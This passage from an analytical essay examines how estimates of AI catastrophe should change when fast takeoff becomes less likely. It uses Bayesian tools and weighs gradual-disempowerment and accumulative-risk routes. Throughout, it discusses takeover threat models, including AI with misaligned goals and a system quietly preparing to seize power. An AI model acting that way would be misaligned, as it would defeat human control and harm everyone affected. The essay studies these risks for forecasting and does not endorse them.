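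Neither the 2020 survey nor this project included a direct question about the risk given a fast takeoff and the risk given a gradual one. Writing one should be possible. *Conditional Trees*, another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran this project, found that structured interviews with experts can produce more informative questions than the usual methods. One question could define a fast takeoff as less than a year between AI that can do all AI research and AI far beyond any human researcher, then ask for the risk if takeoff is fast and the risk if it is slower. A second could ask whether misaligned goals are equally likely in both cases, which would show which people keep s fixed when they change their minds about speed.

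Information about pairs of premises is also missing. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond if several events happened together, and they list the correlations between events as a topic for future work. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett calculated how their respondents' answers for different scenarios were correlated, and found only weak relations. These correlations can't supply the missing information, because six shares that have to add up to 100 percent will have an average correlation of −0.2 if they all vary equally, whatever anyone believes about the routes.

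### When one person's answers move together

The overlap between routes depends on how often the premises are true together in the futures one person considers possible. Even good data on how different people's estimates vary together can't reveal that. Suppose a pessimist gives misaligned goals 60 percent and fast takeoff 70 percent, while an optimist gives them 20 and 30 percent. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but each may think the two premises are independent, in which case learning about takeoff speed should change neither person's view of misaligned goals.

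The answers may also be correlated for a bad reason. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, started from a puzzling survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were *more* opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. He would have expected them to be more willing to consider it. His guess was that people first form a general sense of how bad things will be and then use it to answer every specific question. (The experts may have had a better reason. Some people oppose geoengineering because they fear it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions.)

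Heninger suspected that people do something similar with AI. He listed nine questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good rules for AI research. Some of the answers ought to be related, but it would be surprising if all nine were. He had only a vague impression that people's answers are related in this way. When he checked three pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the answers didn't look correlated. The respondents were not safety researchers, and he couldn't tell whether they had detailed models of the future or no model at all.

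The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the spirit of the essay but replied that its answers on how soon AGI arrives, how fast takeoff is and how likely catastrophe is should be heavily correlated. If AGI is hard to train, it will probably arrive late, and AI will also progress towards it more gradually. In the other direction, a slow takeoff brings AGI forward because useful AI speeds up research earlier. But he thought it obvious that an early arrival and a fast takeoff both raise the risk, since they leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes.

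Kokotajlo seems right about these three, and anyone who sets d(fast) higher than d(gradual) has already accounted for his point about takeoff and risk. But his reasons don't extend to everything on Heninger's list. Another commenter pointed out that pessimists often think institutions can't coordinate at all, which doesn't follow from a belief that AGI will arrive suddenly.

A general factor of doom could distort how someone responds to evidence against fast takeoff. If they decide on the total first, as Heninger suggests, they may keep it and change another estimate to fit. In the three-premise model, raising the probability of competitive pressure from 0.6 to about 0.75 would cancel the effect of lowering that of fast takeoff from 0.4 to 0.1. That increase is suspicious if the person can't name anything they have learned about competition.

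Someone else may feel generally relieved by the news about takeoff. If they also lower the probability of misaligned goals from 0.5 to 0.4 and that of competitive pressure from 0.6 to 0.5, the total falls from 0.219 to 0.134 instead of 0.181, more than twice as far as it should. In both cases, the person can check their update by writing down a reason for each premise they changed. "Takeoff will be gradual, so developers will have longer to find faults" is a reason to lower the probability of misaligned goals, but "The fast scenario was wrong, so things look better" is not.

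### Errors common to all routes

That second reason may still be partly right. If the same people came up with every route, or used the same style of argument for all of them, a mistake about one route is some evidence that they were wrong about the others. The premises could be unrelated and the routes would still be connected through the judgement of the people who assessed them. This differs from a single bad argument supporting two premises, because here the arguments may have nothing in common except the people who found them convincing.

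The pessimist and the optimist can show how much this matters. Suppose a third person has no view of their own and trusts the two equally. This person averages their estimates, which gives 40 percent for misaligned goals and 50 percent for fast takeoff. Then it turns out that takeoff won't be fast. The optimist had given this a probability of 70 percent and the pessimist only 30, so the third person should now trust the optimist by 70 to 30. Their new estimate for misaligned goals is

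0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

If people gradually lose control in half of the futures with misaligned goals, the total is now 0.16. It would have been 0.20 if the third person had left the probability of misaligned goals at 40 percent. The premises are independent for the pessimist and for the optimist, but not for someone who relies on their judgement.

A mistake in an argument can have the same effect. If people with poor judgement are twice as likely to make a certain mistake as people with good judgement, finding it in the pessimist's work should reduce the third person's trust in the pessimist from a half to a third. The third person's probability of misaligned goals then falls from 40 to 33 percent, even if nobody has learned anything new about how training works. If people with good judgement make the mistake nearly as often, the third person has little reason to change either number.

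One reply is that different people argued for the different routes. Christiano and Grace rejected the sudden jump but still worried about misaligned goals. A gradual takeoff would count in favour of their judgement. Suppose the third person also consults someone like them, who gives misaligned goals 60 percent and fast takeoff 30 percent, and trusts all three advisers equally. The average for misaligned goals starts at 47 percent and falls only to 44 when fast takeoff is ruled out. The slower routes lose much less support because one of the people who argued for them was right about the speed of takeoff.

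But people who disagree about takeoff still aren't fully independent, because many of them read the same books, work at the same few organisations and use the same kind of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the 2020 survey, people in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were slightly more worried about failures to solve hard optimization problems. People may choose their field because of what worries them, or they may come to worry about whatever they study, in which case a scenario's estimate partly reflects how many of the respondents work on it.

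When forecasters share errors, their agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of 11 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is slightly less reliable than the average of two independent forecasters.

The participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues treated their peers' judgement as evidence. The worried group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano and Soares, would say that their estimates of catastrophe had halved. If so, the group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent, and if not, it would be 32 percent. The sceptics' median wouldn't change either way. Their most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to at least 5 percent. Rosenberg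 and colleagues think the participants were probably inferring that someone whose reasoning they trust has learned something important if that person changes their mind, rather than just deferring to friends.

This makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose Christiano halved his estimate because of a finding about takeoff speed. Someone who lowered their own estimate because of that finding, and again because Christiano lowered his, would be counting the finding twice. They should respond to his change only to the extent that he knows something they don't, or has thought through the finding's consequences better.

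People who lose trust in a whole style of argument still have to decide what to believe without it. The sceptics in the study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who discards every detailed story about AI might therefore put the probability of catastrophe near zero or remain quite worried, depending on which observation they think applies better to AI.

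Anyone who trusts pessimists less because they were wrong about a sudden jump should also trust optimists less if they wrongly predicted slow progress. Several sceptics in the study acknowledged that AI had advanced faster than earlier forecasts suggested, and METR's 2026 report found a larger speed-up than some well-informed people had expected.

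## Routes that are added or raised after the loss

Someone who stops believing in fast takeoff may keep the same total probability of catastrophe. They might say that a gradual loss of control now worries them more, or that they have since read about dangers they hadn't considered. Either can be a good reason, but it can also be a way to keep a familiar number.

A person's total probability of catastrophe is the weighted average of their probabilities with and without a fast takeoff, so it lies between the two. If ruling out a fast takeoff would leave the total unchanged, confirming one must leave it unchanged too, and a person who expects it to change has made a mistake. This is a case of *conservation of expected evidence*, the principle that, before any evidence arrives, the rises and falls it could cause must cancel out when each is weighted by its probability. The principle follows from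 conditionalisation, the rule that someone who learns a claim should adopt the probabilities they already held on the supposition that it was true. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives conditionalisation as the standard Bayesian rule for learning.

If f is the probability of fast takeoff, the averaging gives

fall if fast takeoff is ruled out = f/(1 − f) × rise if it is confirmed

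If someone gives fast takeoff even odds, ruling it out should lower their probability of catastrophe by as much as confirming it would have raised it. If they give it only a 10 percent chance, and confirming it would have raised their probability by 20 points, ruling it out should lower that probability by only about 2. Someone who never expected a fast takeoff can therefore coherently keep almost the same total, even if the prospect of one terrified them.

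People can also apply the test to their own past reactions. Anyone who raised their estimate when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast should have been ready to lower it if METR had found no speed-up. John Wentworth, who says he doesn't much care about takeoff speeds, passes the test as long as news of a fast takeoff wouldn't alarm him either.

The test concerns what a person expects before they learn the news. By the time they change their mind about takeoff, they have usually learned other things too, so an unchanged total probability of catastrophe can still be right, depending on where the replacement probability came from.

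### Where the replacement comes from

Suppose an estimator has three routes and counts each catastrophe only under the route that causes it. The fast route has a probability of 0.10 and the gradual one 0.05. Another 0.05 is a catch-all, the probability kept for routes that nobody has yet described. The total is 0.20. Evidence then lowers the fast route to 0.02 and leaves the rest alone, so the total drops to 0.12. The estimator now points to some other route as a reason to stay at 0.20. There are four possibilities:

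- **Already counted.** The route was on their list at its present value.
- **In the catch-all.** They hadn't described it, but they had kept some probability for routes of this kind.
- **New to the estimator.** They had neither described it nor kept any probability for it.
- **Raised by new evidence.** It was on the list, and they have since learned something that makes it more likely.

The table works through each case, using a probability of 0.03 for any new route the estimator names. Any added probability is subtracted from the probability of no catastrophe.

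| | Fast | Gradual | Newly named | Catch-all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already counted | 0.02 | 0.05 | | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| In the catch-all | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| New to the estimator | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Raised by new evidence | 0.02 | 0.13 | | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Only a route the estimator had not considered before, or one that new evidence has made more probable, can make up for the loss. For the total probability to return to 0.20, the combined probability of the remaining routes has to rise from 0.10 to 0.18. That requires evidence about twice as probable if one of those routes leads to catastrophe as if none does. If the evidence concerns only the gradual route, the likelihood ratio has to be nearly 3.

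Evidence against fast takeoff can justify part of the increase in the gradual route if that route requires a gradual takeoff. Suppose the fast route fell because the probability of fast takeoff dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. The probability of gradual takeoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the gradual route from 0.05 to 0.09. The total is 0.16, and the remaining 0.04 of the increase still needs a separate reason.

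Adding a route that is new to the estimator raises the total for a reason unrelated to takeoff. If the route's probability should be 0.03 now, it presumably should have been about 0.03 before, and the old total should have been 0.23. The 0.08 reduction still stands, but the estimator has also learned that the earlier total was too low. If the two corrections cancel exactly, the estimator should check whether they stopped looking for new routes once the total felt right again.

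A person can easily claim afterwards that a route was in the catch-all. One check is whether their old total was larger than the sum of the routes they could name. Another is whether the catch-all has shrunk, since naming a route worth 0.03 should reduce a catch-all of 0.05 to 0.02. Someone whose list keeps turning out to be incomplete has a good reason not to shrink it, and Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Grant and Quiggin to set the catch-all from a person's past experience of overlooking things. But that reason would apply whatever happened to fast takeoff.

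### When a possibility first comes to mind

Conditionalisation only redistributes probability among possibilities the estimator has already considered, so it cannot assign any to a route they had never thought of. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for such cases in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One of their examples is Columbus, who could weigh the chances of reaching India, turning back or losing ships, but not the chance of discovering a new continent.

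Ordinary updating rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø reverse this when a new possibility appears, so the old ones give up probability in proportion and the ratios between them stay the same. An estimator with no catch-all might give 0.02 to the fast route, 0.05 to the gradual one and 0.93 to no catastrophe, then hear of a new route and give it 0.10. The three earlier probabilities each shrink by a tenth, and the total probability of catastrophe rises from 0.07 to 0.163. The estimator could instead treat the new route as having always been part of "no catastrophe" and take the whole 0.10 from there, which gives a total of 0.17.

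The difference between these two is small. The choice of 0.10 matters far more, and the rule doesn't supply it. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the revised probabilities. Someone who wants to restore an old total can follow the rule and still pick whatever number restores it.

Steele and Stefánsson object to the part that the rule does settle. In one example, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, an idea that had never occurred to you. An affair now looks less likely relative to them being just warm friends. The ratio between these two old possibilities has changed because a new one explains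 the same evidence, and this does not seem irrational.

Defenders of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party, with all ratios intact, and then learn something from it in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson call the second step odd and unmotivated, since no new information arrives then. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different pair of stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and only then extends their beliefs to it. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slightly less than full confidence in their prior may not appear to follow the rule.

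Steele and Stefánsson seem right that the ratios can change. They also accept that the rule of keeping the old ratios is reasonable where the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. An estimator can therefore sensibly keep the old ratios by default, unless they can say why the new route affects them.

Adding a route sometimes lowers the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone took the spread of AI through government offices as a sign that some system was quietly preparing to seize power. They then read that offices may hand over decisions simply because AI is cheaper, and that this could be dangerous in its own right. If they give the new route a probability of 0.03 and lower their probability of a fast seizure of power from 0.10 to 0.05, the total falls by 0.02.

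The catch-all is in dispute. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a possibility whose content they can't specify, and deny that anyone has shown that rationality requires one. This is a difficulty for scientific theories, but less of one here, because people could recognise the outcome "AI causes a catastrophe by some route not on my list" without having foreseen the route. Many experts seem to hold something like a catch-all, since the "other" category got a median share of 20 percent in the 2020 survey. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who anticipate discovering consequences they cannot yet imagine. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expects to find more routes, and expects their total probability of catastrophe to rise when they do, should raise it now.

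### How a longer list raises an estimate

Spelling out the routes may by itself raise even an honest estimator's probability. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" cover the same deaths. In their experiment, participants put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When the parts were judged separately, the average estimates were 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent.

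Participants may have taken the list as a hint that these causes were important. To check, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake a telephone digit for a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In the theory, each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strongly the evidence that comes to mind speaks for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

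s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its support. Suppose catastrophe has a support of 1 and no catastrophe has a support of 4, so the estimated probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. Doubts about fast takeoff reduce the support for catastrophe to 0.6, and the estimate drops to 13 percent. The estimator then reads a detailed account of three gradual routes. If the detail raises the support back to 1, the estimate returns to 20 percent, although the estimator may have learned no new facts.

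The higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the 73 percent estimate from the list was closer to the truth than the 58 percent estimate from the short description. A list can remind people of real possibilities that a short description leaves out. But listing cases doesn't always raise the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how representative the listed cases were of their category, and their results went against the theory's prediction.

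The theory also suggests a check, because listing ways the alternative could come true should lower the estimate. Someone who has just written down six ways to lose control gradually can spend as long listing ways people might keep it. For example, unions and voters might resist, courts might insist on human decisions, firms might lose money on systems they can't supervise, and governments might tax AI and share the proceeds. If this second list raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 4 to 6, and the estimate falls from 20 percent to 14, then the original estimate was partly due to the length of the first list.

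### Gradual disempowerment

Two papers describe in detail the slower routes that are natural candidates for a replacement. The better known, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote, shop and protest, but also because these systems can't run without human work. Employers need workers, who then have money to spend as consumers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and so does much of the reason to give people what they want.

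Competition drives the process. Firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice and use the state to protect themselves, this can move the problem without solving it. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, for example, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably, so an estimator who counts only extinction has to give this route a lower probability than they would.

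Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a jump in capability or an AI that schemes. It doesn't even require misaligned goals, because each system may do exactly what its owner asks while their combined effect drifts away from what people want. Its probability is therefore not limited by the probability of misaligned goals, as it is for most of the other routes. Like sudden takeover, it requires AI that outperforms people at nearly everything and a failure to stop it in time. It also relies heavily on competitive pressure, which makes a sudden takeover more likely but isn't essential to one. Good news about alignment would therefore lower the probability of gradual disempowerment only slightly, while evidence that firms can keep people in charge and stay competitive would lower it more.

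Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on argument and analogy. They note that wages have taken a stable share of about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. These figures show how much the economy relies on people today, but they don't show that this reliance will end. For states, the main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. That pattern is real, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the income alone doesn't determine the outcome.

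Whether the paper can raise a reader's total probability of catastrophe depends on which routes they had already counted. Readers who knew Christiano's account of getting what you measure had already counted much of this route. For them, the paper mainly adds the argument that economy, culture and state weaken one another, which could justify a modest increase. For readers who had considered only sudden takeover, the whole route is new.

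In the three-premise model, doubling the chance of losing influence under competitive pressure from 0.1 to 0.2 was enough to cancel the fall in the probability of fast takeoff. A better description of the mechanism hardly justifies a doubling on its own. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. A steep rise in these figures, together with a falling wage share, would be the kind of evidence needed to support a higher estimate.

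### The accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have all been growing for years, though none would have been existential alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off a financial crash, which leads to riots, and people who no longer believe anything they read can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

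In the sudden takeover hypothesis, a single superintelligence reaches every part of society at once and removes whatever could hold it back. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems each damage one part of society, and the damage combines. Like gradual disempowerment, the accumulative route requires neither fast takeoff nor misaligned goals, since criminals and governments do much of the harm with AI that obeys them. It has even less in common with sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment does, because it doesn't require AI that is generally more capable than people. The accumulative and sudden takeover routes both assume that crucial infrastructure is vulnerable and that institutions fail to respond in time.

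Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how parts of a larger whole affect one another. She points to trading errors that set off chains of automated responses and to power station failures that spread through a grid. These examples show that small failures can become large ones, but they are weaker evidence that a large failure can become one humanity never recovers from. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that a badly disrupted world can recover.

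The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, limits what the route can add. Suppose the harms have a 30 percent chance of building up this far, a trigger then has a 50 percent chance of causing a collapse, and the collapse has a 10 percent chance of being permanent. The route's probability is then 1.5 percent. Most of the news that people would cite as evidence for it, such as a wave of deepfakes or a serious cyberattack, concerns the build-up. Even if the build-up and the collapse were both certain, the route's probability would be only 10 percent. Kasirzadeh gives no probability and says that researchers still have to develop simulations and ways to quantify the risk. She sees no inherent reason to consider this hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but a reader can accept all of this without raising their estimate.

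Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both papers for including only feedback that makes things worse. In his view they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted, redirected or regulated new technologies. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in both accounts the resistance fails or provokes something worse, and neither paper shows that this is the usual result. If resistance would succeed half the time, an estimator who had left it out should halve the route's probability. But Jedlička also thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could cause some of the greatest disruption.

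Adding both papers' routes to a list also risks counting the same futures twice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as a single pathway. It uses Kasirzadeh's definition, small disruptions that build up until a critical event, and illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to live. The routes differ in that the economy may flourish in one and collapses in the other, but both include mass unemployment and weakened democracies. If each route has a probability of 0.04 and half of each overlaps with the other, together they add 0.06 rather than 0.08.

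*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a route related to Kasirzadeh's, in which several harms from AI interact and together cause a catastrophe. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with and that no single actor dominates, so evidence against fast takeoff makes his conditions more likely to hold. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a mission could fail. He deliberately concentrates on what might go wrong, and wants only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to explore. That is a good reason to study the route, but an estimator can't derive a probability from it.

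### Whether the slow routes arrived conveniently late

For years the main argument for an AI catastrophe concerned a sudden takeover. As people came to doubt parts of that argument, new papers appeared that reach a similar conclusion without those parts. A sceptic may find the timing suspicious. If every failed argument is replaced by another, no evidence will ever lower the total probability of catastrophe.

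Earlier work partly resolves the concern about added routes, because its dates show that nobody invented the slow routes to replace the fast one. Kulveit and colleagues build on Christiano's 2019 essay and on 2018 work by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz about technology that replaces workers outright. In 2016, Sotala had already described a gradual shift of power to AI. Kasirzadeh traces the worry about machines dominating humanity back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined people becoming a little more subservient to their machines every day, about a century before I. J. Good wrote about "ultraintelligent machines".

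The sceptic can reply that an old idea may still gain new advocates at a convenient moment. Adamczewski noticed in 2019 that people had changed their arguments without acknowledging it, and the date of a publication doesn't show how probable anyone thought its conclusion was at the time. The shift in attention has an innocent explanation, since people who expect a sudden takeover within a few years have little reason to work out what would happen over the following fifty. But someone who pays more attention to a route may mistakenly feel that it has become more likely.

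The reply that appeals to publication dates also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep their old total. The longer a route has been in print, the more likely it is that a well-informed person had already counted it, and a route they had already counted can't replace the probability they lost. Someone who gave gradual loss of control 5 percent in 2022 and gives it 13 percent now should be able to say what they have learned about it since then.
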